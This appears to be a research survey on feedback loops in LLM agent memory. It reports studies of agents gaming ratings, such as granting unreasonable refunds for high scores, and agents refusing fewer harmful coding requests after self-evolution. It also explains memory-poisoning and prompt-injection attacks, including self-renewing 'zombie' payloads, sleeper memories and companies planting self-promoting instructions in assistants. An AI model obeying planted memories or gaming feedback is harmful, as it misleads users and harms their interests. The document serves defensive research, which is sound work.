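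With the coarse evaluator, the same rule lowered the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08% and AgentDriver's from 37.04% to 34.02%, while EHRAgent's rose by 0.7 points. An evaluator that misjudges results can admit bad records and later delete good ones. The strict evaluator avoids both errors because it has the correct answer to every task, which a deployed agent usually doesn't have.

A simpler rule deleted records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved over the last 200 or 300 tasks. Under strict filtering, this cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 while accuracy stayed at about 39%. Across all three agents and both evaluators, accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points. This suggests that most stored records have little effect on accuracy, and that the harm comes from a smaller number that the agent keeps retrieving.

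The history-based rule also removed records that were correct but unhelpful. For EHRAgent, many deleted records came from questions that looked similar to the current one but led the agent to write quite different code. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. A strict check when a record is stored can't detect it, because the stored answer may be right for its own task.

### How a rule can return after its deletion

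So far, the stored item has been the record of a task. When it is a general rule instead, what Wang and colleagues call error reproduction can bring an error back even after the rule is gone.

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has stored the rule "search the cabinets before you use the microwave". The microwave is in plain view, so the search only wastes time.

1. The user asks for a hot egg. The agent retrieves the rule, searches three cabinets, then heats the egg.
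2. The task counts as a success, and the agent stores the full sequence of actions.
3. The operator notices the rule and deletes it.
4. Later, the software asks the LLM to find out what successful attempts have in common. Several of them begin with a search of the cabinets, so the LLM writes the rule again.

The LLM did not read the old rule in the last step, but the rule still influenced that step through its effects on earlier actions. Deleting a rule doesn't revise the records made under its influence or delete other rules already derived from those records, so a cleanup may have to trace both.

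Wang and colleagues divide the process into three probabilities. A rule counts as flagged if an evaluation has associated it with worse results. Each time the system derives a new rule from a set of records, let

- $q$ be the chance that at least one of those records dates from a task in which a flagged rule was in the agent's context,
- $\alpha$ be the chance that the new rule is itself flagged, given such exposure, and
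- $\eta$ be the chance that the system then admits this flagged rule to its permanent memory.

The chance that all three happen is

$$q \times \alpha \times \eta.$$

If $q = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.5$, then 6% of attempts to derive a rule follow exposure to an earlier flagged rule and store a new flagged rule. An operator can reduce this to zero by excluding every exposed record ($q = 0$) or rejecting every flagged rule ($\eta = 0$), but both require knowing which rules to flag.

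Wang and colleagues warn that $\alpha$ is neither a causal effect nor a growth factor. If 30% of the rules derived from unexposed records were also flagged, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 would mean that exposure made no difference. Even a high $\alpha$ describes only a single attempt to derive a rule. To estimate the loop gain, one would also need to know how many rules the system derives while the old one is stored, and how many of the flagged rules would have appeared anyway.

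### Using a rule once and discarding it

If stored rules cause trouble, an agent could instead derive guidance as needed and then discard it. Wang and colleagues call their version of this design Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps records of its past attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, it either reads similar records directly or asks the LLM to turn them into guidance. The guidance can describe action patterns from successful attempts, set out a broader strategy, or warn against mistakes from failed attempts. The agent chooses among these four options based on how each did on similar tasks. It uses a rule modelled on the bandit algorithm UCB, with a small penalty for each extra LLM call.

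They tested the design with Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world), WebShop (finding products to match a shopper's request) and ScienceWorld (simulated school science). Each agent did ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The figures are final success rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

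| What the agent keeps and retrieves | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records only, with guidance discarded after use | 59.9% |
| Records only, without derived guidance | 53.5% |
| Records and derived rules | 49.3% |
| Derived rules only | 49.0% |

Adding rules to a memory of past attempts lowered the average by about four points. However, all designs had the same limit on text in the agent's context, so even correct rules may have displaced useful records. With Gemma, the agent that kept both rules and records did better on WebShop and ScienceWorld than the agent that kept only records.

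The agent that discarded its guidance differed from the others in several ways, including its choice among the four options. A narrower test changed only whether the agent stored the guidance after using it. The first column of results, from the main experiment, shows the same models without memory.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
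| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding guidance worked better than storing it in all four cases. For Llama, storing it either removed almost all the benefit of having a memory or made results worse than having no memory. Qwen lost much less, perhaps because it wrote better rules or was better at ignoring bad ones.

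Discarding the guidance breaks only part of the loop. In the kitchen example, the records of needless searches would remain, and the LLM could infer the same bad rule from them again for every task. The test shows that storing guidance did harm, but the harm could have come from reusing bad rules directly, from rules that didn't fit the new task, or from errors that reappeared in new rules.

### Evidence for reproduction itself

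Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of stored rules to test directly whether bad rules produce more bad rules. They flagged a rule if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules descended from flagged rules were more often flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

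This evidence is only correlational, and difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any copying. An accurate rule about heating food will look harmful if it is retrieved mainly for hard tasks, because those tasks often fail. A new rule derived from records of those tasks will also tend to be retrieved for hard tasks, so it will look harmful too.

The flags are unreliable for rarely used rules, because a rule can be flagged after only three retrievals. If an agent normally succeeds at half its tasks, a harmless rule retrieved exactly three times has about a 50% chance of being flagged through bad luck. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't have the number of rules in each group and haven't checked the totals against the detailed logs. The audit is consistent with error reproduction, but it can't show how often it happens.

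Two smaller experiments controlled what went into the memory. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. Each pair had a correct and an incorrect procedure for the same purpose. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks and succeeded in 23% without any skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, it completed about five more tasks with the correct ones and about one fewer with the incorrect ones. The agent stored nothing during this test, so the test measures a skill's immediate effect, not whether it leads the agent to store more like it.

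In the second experiment, GPT-5.5 checked every new skill before it entered a WebShop agent's memory. This raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored skills from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers gave the approved skills to the Anti-Persistence agent as a fixed library, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The library couldn't grow and its skills had passed a check, so a growing stock of faulty rules can't explain the fall. The result suggests that stored guidance that doesn't suit the task can do harm just by being present, which may be part of why discarding it helps.

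### Successes that teach the wrong lesson

In the work discussed so far, an evaluator could in principle tell a good result from a bad one. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) study cases where the agent learns something harmful from results that look good. They use "misevolution" for any harmful change that arises as an agent improves itself through its memory, tools, working procedures or further training of its model.

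Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of real software problems and distill strategies from them. They then put these strategies in the agent's context and asked it to write harmful programs. The agent had refused 99.4% of such requests before it had any memory, but now refused only 54.4%. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's parameters had not changed. The strategies may all have been good for fixing software, so a filter that checked them only for technical accuracy could have passed them all.

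In another test, the researchers gave seven LLMs a new request along with a short history of past actions and the feedback on them. They wrote 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good feedback, so the agent told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, though GPT-5 did so less often than the others. None did so without the memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the test shows how agents respond to misleading experience but not how often they accumulate it.

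In a customer service simulation, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built its own history by answering customers over 100 rounds and storing their ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

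This is close to a complete loop, since the agent's own action produced the record that changed its later actions. However, the evidence comes from a single simulated history, with only ten test requests at each point. The sudden change resembles the effect of a lucky early draw in the urn models, but finding out how often one generous refund has this effect would require repeated runs.

The history-based deletion rule from earlier would not help here if it used customer ratings to judge success. The refund record has a high rating, and later records that follow its example will have high ratings too. Only an evaluator that also checks records against the company's refund policy could identify the problem.

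Shao and colleagues added a reminder that memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average share of unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The reminder weakened the influence of the memories but did not restore the agents' original behaviour.

A feedback loop can also run through the user's replies. Lin and colleagues describe research in which agents mention or assume something they have stored about a user, and the user's reply then reinforces the stored profile. If an assistant has stored that a user is a beginner and offers only simple explanations, the user's follow-up questions may look like a beginner's.

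### When one user's rule reaches another

A stored item can also be right for the user who supplied it but wrong for others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unintentional cross-user contamination in *No Attacker Needed*. In their example, a hospital user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, and the agent stores the exchange. When another user later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent gives a count for the wrong period.

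The experiment used GPT-4o in two kinds of shared system. One was EHRAgent with a common memory, tested on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other was an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace that kept everyone's past conversations in its context. The researchers wrote 34 harmless conventions, such as a preference for rounded costs, and paired each with up to three related tasks from another user, keeping only tasks the agent completed correctly without the convention. With the convention in memory, the outcome changed in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack.

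The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors and tasks that those conventions could affect. The rates therefore show how easily an agent applies a convention to the wrong person under those conditions, but not how often this happens in an office. Some of the more detailed figures also depend on few examples. The highest rate, 88.9% for changed meanings of words on eICU, comes from three conventions and at most 27 runs.

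Another experiment found much less misuse. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the shared memory labels every preference with the user it came from, and the agent is instructed to prioritize the current user's preferences. Repeated checks confirmed that an agent using a DeepSeek model misused another user's preference in about 5% of one set of 1,743 cases. The labels may have helped, but the two studies also used different tasks and counting methods, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the labels' effect.

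Yang, Li and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which an LLM rewrites each exchange before storage to remove personal conventions. This reduced contamination from 57% to 6% on Slack, from 71% to 33% on eICU, and only from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. The hospital agent stores its code as well as the conversation, and the rewriting didn't fully clean the code. If a user had asked for rounded costs, for example, the rewriting removed the request from the text but left the rounding command in the code. Agents copied such code more often on MIMIC-III, probably because its more complicated structure made new code harder to write.

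Conventions about how to carry out a task were the hardest to remove. Contamination of this kind fell only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. A method of counting patients can shape the whole program, whereas a rounding rule may occupy a single command.

Programs that agents write can carry other faults from task to task. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of related tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write and save a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second task made security important, for instance because the archive might contain a file path meant to overwrite something outside the chosen folder. Depending on the model, the saved tool was insecure in 24% to 48% of cases. It had worked correctly in the first task, so that result gave the agent no reason to discard it.

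Users may not notice when a stored program gives them a wrong result. On eICU, 98% of the contaminated runs without cleaning ended in a wrong answer and 2% in no answer. On MIMIC-III, 41% ended in no answer, which at least lets the user see that something failed.

The contamination experiment stops at the second user's answer, so it measures persistence and influence but not further spread. If EHRAgent also saved the program behind that answer, a third user's question could retrieve two programs that round the costs, even though only the first user had asked for rounding.

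## Does a poisoned memory fade, persist or spread in tests?

To learn whether a poisoned record spreads, researchers have to let the agent keep working and storing new records as usual after the poisoned one is added. Yang and colleagues do this in MemoryDojo, a set of test tasks that runs for up to 60 sessions. Several other tests of memory poisoning stop one session after the poisoning, so they can measure whether a poisoned record survives and does harm, but not what happens to it after that.

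Whether a poisoned record faded or persisted depended mainly on how it got back into the LLM's context. It usually faded when the agent searched its memory for each task and harmless records kept accumulating. It persisted when the memory system showed it to the LLM in every session, or when the agent kept returning to the attacker's page. Copied or rewritten versions appeared in all five memory systems that MemoryDojo covers, but none of these tests shows them multiplying through copying alone.

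### One hostile text and many later tasks

An agent in MemoryDojo does a series of ordinary tasks, such as creating a calendar event from emails or refunding a payment. Each task is a separate session, and only the agent's memory and the state of the mailbox, bank account and other tools carry over. In one session, normally the first, the researchers add the attacker's text to the result of a single tool call. After that session, the agent sees the text again only if its memory returns it. The text is meant to make the agent take one unwanted action in later tasks, such as transferring ten dollars to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel.

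The benchmark has 155 of these series. In 93 of them, which have 3 to 35 sessions each, all the tasks belong to one of four areas (office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack). Another 31 mix the four areas and have 5 to 60 sessions each. The last 31 use the same mixed tasks, but the agent starts with a memory of about 50 ordinary conversations.

Yang and colleagues separately measure whether the attacker's text is stored, whether it is retrieved, and whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. After the poisoned session, an LLM judge checks the memory for the text and counts it as stored if it appears word for word, reworded or in part. For each later task, the judge applies the same test to the records that the memory system retrieves.

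To tell persistence from propagation, they compare the memory just before and just after the poisoned session. Poisoned entries created or changed in that session count as originals, and any that appear later count as descendants.

The table covers the 93 series within a single area, run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and a simple version of the attacker's text. "Stored" is a share of all series, and the next two columns are shares of all later tasks. The last column covers only later tasks that retrieved poison and gives the share in which at least one retrieved poisoned item was a descendant.

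| Memory system | What it mainly keeps | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Included a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | One note per session, linked to related notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | Sessions, and facts about how people and things are related | 98% | 33% | 8% | 18% |
| Letta | A core memory shown in every session, plus searchable archives | 99% | 65% | 15% | 23% |
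| Mem0 | Short facts taken from each session | 61% | 57% | 8% | 22% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the sessions they came from | 98% | 86% | 20% | 38% |

### Losses between storage and action

Getting the poisoned text stored was easier for the attacker than the later steps. Mem0 was the only system that often failed to keep the text, probably because its LLM reduces each session to short facts and omits much of the rest.

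The systems differed more in what they retrieved. Graphiti keeps whole sessions, but its search returns only the facts it has extracted from them. In one banking series that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text exactly, but the facts it returned did not include it. Memora can retrieve the attacker's text through a harmless fact. When the fact matches a request, Memora follows its link to the original session, which contains the text.

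When the agent retrieved poisoned text, it took the unwanted action in only about 23% of tasks (14% with Mem0). Multiplying this rate by the retrieval rate gives the share of all later tasks with an unwanted action. For A-MEM, 90% times 23% gives the 21% in the table.

The retrieval rates are high partly because most of the series are short. A-MEM writes one note per session and returns up to five notes. Judging by the lengths of the series, it had no more than five notes to choose from in 58% of the later tasks, so it was almost certain to return the poisoned one. An agent with months of records would have far more notes to choose from.

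An average over tasks also hides differences between series. The agent took the unwanted action at least once in 46% of the series with A-MEM, compared with 17% with Letta. The rates per task were much closer, at 21% and 15%, so an agent with Letta that acted on the poison once probably did so again in most of its later tasks.

Yang and colleagues then had an LLM revise the attacker's text to suit each memory system. This raised the share of later tasks with an unwanted action in all five systems, to between 9% and 46%. In every system except Mem0, the retrieval rate changed by less than eight percentage points, so most of the increase came from agents obeying the text more often. Agents also obeyed more often in later sessions than in the session where they first read the text. With A-MEM, for example, 19% of agents took the unwanted action in the first session, but it occurred in 44% of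 later tasks. Testing only the first session would therefore have greatly understated the danger.

The choice of LLM also mattered. With Letta and GPT-5.6-Luna, 72% of later tasks retrieved the revised text and 46% ended in the unwanted action. With Letta and GLM-5.3-Flash, every later task retrieved the text, but only 15% ended in the unwanted action. The text had been revised for GPT-5.6-Luna, which may explain part of the difference.

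### Related and unrelated requests

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies "sleeper" memories, false statements about the user that have no effect until a relevant request comes up. For example, a web page might lead an assistant to store that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which would matter only when the user next went shopping. The researchers tested six LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

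The storage test used 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. In one setup, the assistant decided what to save, while in the other, a separate program read the user's question and the assistant's reply and saved what seemed useful. For the later stages, the researchers placed 400 of the false memories in a store with harmless ones and started a new session. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six LLMs. The retrieval rates are for a setup in which another LLM chooses the relevant memories.

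| Stage | Memories about opinions and preferences | Memories about actions with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by the assistant | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Stored by a separate program | 14–86% | 5.5–83% |
| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Used once in context, related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Used once in context, unrelated request | 0–6% | 6–17% |

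Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest storage rate in every row, and it often openly refused to save what a document told it to. But once a false memory about tools was in its context and the request was related, Claude acted on the memory in 60% of cases.

Success depended more on whether the request was related to the false memory than on which LLM was used. Measured from the document through to the later behaviour, attacks that planted false opinions and preferences succeeded in 41% to 74% of related cases and at most 1% of unrelated ones. Attacks that planted false memories about tools succeeded in 3% to 66% of related cases and at most 5% of unrelated ones.

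The retrieval method can remove some of this protection. Pulipaka and colleagues also searched a store of 40 to 60 memories by embedding similarity. When the search returned 15 memories, it included false opinions for 34% to 44% of unrelated requests, compared with 3% to 6% when it returned only five. Even with a limit of five, false memories about tools came back for 98% or 99% of unrelated requests, because requests to an agent tend to resemble stored instructions about how to work.

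MemoryDojo found a similar pattern in its mixed series. Agents took the unwanted action in 11% to 38% of tasks from the attacked area, such as banking tasks after an attack aimed at payments, depending on the memory system. In tasks from the other three areas, the rate was 0% to 6%. Retrieval of the poisoned memory fell less steeply than the rate of unwanted actions. A-MEM still retrieved it for 66% of the tasks outside the attacked area, but the agent acted on it in only about one in twenty of those.

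### A few records can fill the search results

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) measured only retrieval. It tested a data-analysis assistant built on GPT-4o with a memory of 110 worked examples. Ten of these recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. For each request, the assistant ran one search for shared words and another for similar meaning, and each could return up to three examples.

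Over 12 requests, the searches returned 48 records for the agent to read, and 23 of them (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the memory. The researchers had written the poisoned records to resemble common requests, and a record needed to do well in only one of the two searches to be returned.

The 48% figure comes from a single set of searches in a memory that the researchers had composed, so it doesn't show growth. The attacker's document supplied both the 100 harmless records and the ten poisoned ones, and the researchers also wrote the 12 requests. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they report only which records the searches returned. In MemoryDojo, retrieval led to the unwanted action less than a quarter of the time with the simple text, so 48% is better read as a measure of the agent's exposure to poisoned records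 than as a rate of harm.

### When the system loads memory by itself

Dash and colleagues used their benchmark, MPBench, to compare two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that run on the same LLM, GPT-OSS-120B. In each of 3,240 test cases, the agent read hostile material during a task and received a related request in a later session. OpenClaw stored the poison in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Of the items each agent stored, 17% influenced OpenClaw in the later session and 65% influenced Hermes. Averaged over the types of attack, the poison was stored and then influenced later behaviour in about 5% of OpenClaw cases and 43% of Hermes cases.

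Dash and colleagues call the second measure "retrieval success", but they count a case only if the agent's answer or action reflects the poison. In MemoryDojo, a task counts as a retrieval even if the agent ignores what it reads, so the two rates are not comparable.

Since both agents use the same LLM, the gap must come mainly from the software around it. Hermes saves material more readily, and it copies its stored memory into the LLM's standing instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to run a search, so an item stored there may have no effect because the agent never looks it up. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap automatic loading explains, because the two agents differ in several ways.

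### What makes the effect fade

In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues compared the first ten sessions after a poisoned session with those more than 30 sessions after it. The share of tasks with an unwanted action fell for four of the five memory systems (A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora), and their retrieval rates mostly fell as well. With Letta, the share stayed at around 15% throughout, and the system still retrieved the poison in more than half of the tasks in the most distant sessions. Letta includes its core memory in every session whatever the task, so an instruction stored there doesn't have to be found by a search.

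The tasks compared differ somewhat at each distance. Only six of the 31 mixed series run more than 30 sessions past the first, so the figures for the greatest distances come from those six.

Two further tests varied what the memory already held when the poison arrived. In the first, the researchers inserted the revised text at the midpoint of the single-area series instead of in the first session. In the second, they gave the agent its earlier conversations, about 50 of them, before it started on the mixed series. The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent took the unwanted action. The first two columns of figures form one comparison, and the last two form another. The mixed series have lower rates to begin with because most of their tasks fall outside the attacked area.

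| Memory system | Single area, first session | Single area, midpoint | Mixed areas, empty memory | Mixed areas, about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44% | 32% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 9% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 46% | 7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 25% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 30% | 23% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Insertion at the midpoint weakened the effect in every system except Mem0, whose rate rose by four points. Chance could easily explain the rise, since the two rates were measured on 709 and 376 later tasks and the tasks within a series are not independent.

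The midpoint test probably understates the advantage of arriving early. Of the 93 series, 84 have ten sessions or fewer, so the memory usually held records of only a few earlier tasks when the poison arrived. Poison that arrives at the midpoint also has fewer sessions left to fade, so its average covers only tasks soon after insertion, while the average for early poison includes later tasks too.

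The earlier, harmless conversations had a larger effect. The memory systems stored the attacker's text about as often as they did without them, and Pulipaka and colleagues likewise found that existing memories made little difference to storage for most of the LLMs they tested. But the share of later tasks that retrieved the text dropped from 70% to 38% with A-MEM and from 74% to 44% with Memora. When these two systems did retrieve it, the agent obeyed it about as often as before, in 11% to 12% of cases. The harmless conversations therefore seem to have worked by taking up places in the search results.

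In A-MEM, the conversations made the memory roughly four times as large on average, but retrieval of the poisoned record fell by less than half, so that record evidently matched the tasks better than a typical record did. The conversations still displaced it often, even though they had no particular connection to the tasks (in one, a user asks for documentaries to watch). Unrelated records can therefore give more protection than one would expect if the search ranked records purely by subject.

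Poisoned memories also interfered with legitimate ones. When the researchers asked a question about the earlier conversations at the end of each series, agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 answered less accurately if their memory had been poisoned.

Timing mattered most in Letta. When the memory was empty, the attacker's text often got into the core memory and stayed there. When the memory already held about 50 conversations, the text came back in only 8% of later tasks, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core and how it summarises new material. If so, whatever gets in first has a lasting advantage in a small memory that the agent reads every session, whether it is poisoned or harmless.

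### Evidence of spread

Descendants appeared in all five systems. With the simple text, however, 60% to 82% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved only the original entry, and at most 8% retrieved descendants without the original. Descendants were more common with the revised text, where 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved them.

These descendants arose even though MemoryDojo blocks one route of copying. After each session, the system stores the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, but not the memories retrieved at the start. In the Norvik example, if the agent retrieved the false note and ignored it, the new record would not mention Norvik. The false claim can get into a new record if the agent repeats it or acts on it. Some of the memory systems can also spread it themselves. A-MEM, for instance, may revise old notes when it links new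 ones to them.

With A-MEM, 90% of later tasks retrieved the simple text but only 21% ended in the unwanted action, so in 69% of tasks the agent retrieved the poison without acting on it. An agent that saved its entire context would store another copy after each of those tasks too, so its loop gain could be much higher than the gain in MemoryDojo.

Yang and colleagues point out that descendants and stronger effects occurred together, and suggest that several poisoned records can make an instruction look like an established practice. Obeying more often could also create more descendants, because the agent stores a record each time it performs the unwanted action. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to delete the descendants in some runs and see whether the agent then obeyed less.

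We also can't calculate the loop gain from the published shares. They count tasks in which at least one descendant came back, so a memory with one descendant and a memory with fifty can give the same result. In four of the systems, the decline with distance is evidence against runaway growth relative to the harmless records, but the number of poisoned records may still have risen, only more slowly than the number of harmless ones.

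Dash and colleagues describe how Hermes could strengthen poison over time. Hermes turns finished tasks into reusable procedures, revises them after use, and treats any step that ran without an error as sound. A harmful step that runs without an error could become more firmly established with every use, and later steps might come to depend on it. This resembles the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues studied. But MPBench has only one later session per case, so it doesn't show whether this strengthening happens.

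### Repeated exposure or self-copying?

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report much stronger persistence than MemoryDojo found. They tested agents based on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory. One was a sliding window, which drops the oldest text as new text comes in, and the other was a searchable store of 3,000 entries. The agent first received tasks (three for the window, 300 for the store) designed to lead it to a page with the attacker's text, and then 20 unrelated tasks.

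In the sliding window, ordinary hostile texts disappeared once enough new material had come in. The text designed to last stayed throughout the test because it repeatedly sent the agent back to the attacker's page, and each visit added a new copy before the old one dropped out.

This is a feedback loop because the stored text causes the visit and the visit renews the stored text. But the loop depends on the attacker keeping the page online. If the page disappeared, the copies already in the window should eventually drop out, unless the agent had also followed the text's instruction to write it into its notes. *Zombie Agents* doesn't report a test with the page removed.

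The searchable store accumulated about 240 copies in 300 rounds, or about 0.8 per round, compared with about 100 copies for the ordinary texts. A memory system that saved the text on four visits out of five would reach the same total without ever copying an old record, so this count doesn't show that the text multiplied.

The ordinary texts cannot renew themselves, so their 100 or so copies show roughly what repeated exposure can produce alone. About 140 copies of the designed text remain unexplained. The designed text may have been more likely to enter the memory on each visit, it may have caused extra visits, or the agent may have copied it from records it already had. The published totals could have arisen without any self-copying. If each visit was no more likely to add the designed text than an ordinary one, extra visits and self-copying together would account for the roughly 140 copies.

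A clearer test would block the page after the first phase and then count new copies. Wu and colleagues did nearly this with their coding agents. After they removed the skills they had planted, the poisoned share grew for only two of six LLMs.

The number of copies affected retrieval, whatever their origin. The copies made up about 8% of the store, but when the search returned 50 records, about 23 were poisoned, because the text was written to match requests on many subjects. Poisoned records were also overrepresented in the search results in *MemoryGraft*.

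The measured runs in *Zombie Agents* involved at least three rounds of exposure, although the paper presents the attack as a way for one exposure to cause lasting control. MemoryDojo is better evidence about single exposures, because one exposure influenced later tasks in all five systems. It also suggests that the effect usually weakens over time, unless the text enters a part of memory that the agent reads in every session.

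### Raw history and reflections

In *Zombie Agents*, the attack's success rate depended heavily on how the agent stored its history. An agent that kept the raw history carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of the later tasks. The rate was about 12% when an LLM first turned the history into reflections on what had happened, and between 3% and 15% when the LLM distilled it into refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues attribute the drop to the rewriting, which sometimes discards a long hostile instruction as irrelevant.

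They don't regard this as a defence, because instructions may survive as permanent rules, which can look more authoritative than a passage from an old web page. Still, a fall from 77% to 15% or less is substantial. It also fits the results for Mem0, which extracts short facts and was the only system in MemoryDojo that often failed to store the poison.

However, an attacker can adapt the hostile text to the rewriting. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues revised the text to suit Mem0, Mem0 stored it in 77% of series, up from 61%, and the agent acted on it in 21% of later tasks, up from 8%. *Zombie Agents* describes persistence techniques designed for sliding windows and searchable stores, but none adapted to reflections. The low rates for reflections may therefore show how well rewriting works against text that wasn't written to withstand rewriting.

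## What happens when an assistant with memory makes the recommendations?

An assistant that remembers its user and suggests what to buy has both the recommender's cycle and the agent's. Suppose the office agent now suggests products to the office manager instead of placing orders itself, and its memory still holds the false note that Norvik is the preferred supplier.

1. The manager asks for a desk lamp. The assistant retrieves the note and suggests a lamp from Norvik.
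2. The lamp looks fine, so she buys it.
3. The assistant stores the purchase as a sign that she likes Norvik.
4. When she asks for a chair, the assistant finds two records in Norvik's favour, and one of them describes a genuine purchase.

That purchase is weak evidence of a preference, because she didn't compare the lamp with others. Suppose a manager who prefers Norvik would accept 90% of such suggestions, and an indifferent one would accept 70%. If the two kinds of manager were equally likely at the start, one acceptance raises the probability that she prefers Norvik from 50% to 56%. An assistant that then stores "prefers Norvik" is recording as fact something only slightly more likely than not.

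The evidence is much better for some links in this cycle than for others.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A false preference enters the assistant's memory | Laboratory measurements, and attempts by companies in ordinary use |
| The stored preference changes a recommendation | Laboratory measurements |
| The user accepts the suggestion because of its prominence | Experiments with people on ranked lists, simulated users elsewhere |
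| The system stores the acceptance as a preference | Part of the design of some experimental recommenders |
| Stored acceptances bring more of the same | Simulations |
| The recommendation reaches other users | Simulations in which products have shared memories, conjecture for published text |

The complete cycle, with a real person and a commercial assistant, remains conjecture.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

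In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to add instructions favoring themselves to the memories of AI assistants, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts were embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons or similar share links. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with the prompt already filled in, asking it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

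All 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, and one promoted a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate such links, so a company needs little expertise to try it.

These figures count attempts, not altered recommendations or sales. They don't show how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the link's instructions. They are also a poor measure of how common the practice is, because they cover only links in emails and count each prompt once, however many people received it. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The post's story of a finance chief who commits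 millions to a supplier planted in the assistant's memory is invented.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads hidden text on a web page and stores a false "official" travel provider. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that provider. According to TechRadar, researchers have already demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These demonstrations show that an attack can work on a commercial product, but not how often it changes what real users receive.

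### When memory makes an assistant too agreeable

A stored preference can influence an answer that should not depend on it. LLMs tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which the assistant defers to stored beliefs or personal attributes of the user when a question calls for a neutral, factual answer.

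*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) notes that most tests of sycophancy put the user's opinion in the current request. With memory, an opinion, preference or past decision may instead come from a conversation months ago. The assistant fails if it relies on that memory when the task calls for facts or newer information, or when the memory doesn't apply to the task.

Recommendations make this hard to judge because the assistant often should use a preference. If the manager asks which lamp she would like, her taste is relevant. If she asks which lamp uses the least electricity, a stored preference for Norvik should not affect the answer. So even a true record can be useful for one question and harmful for the next.

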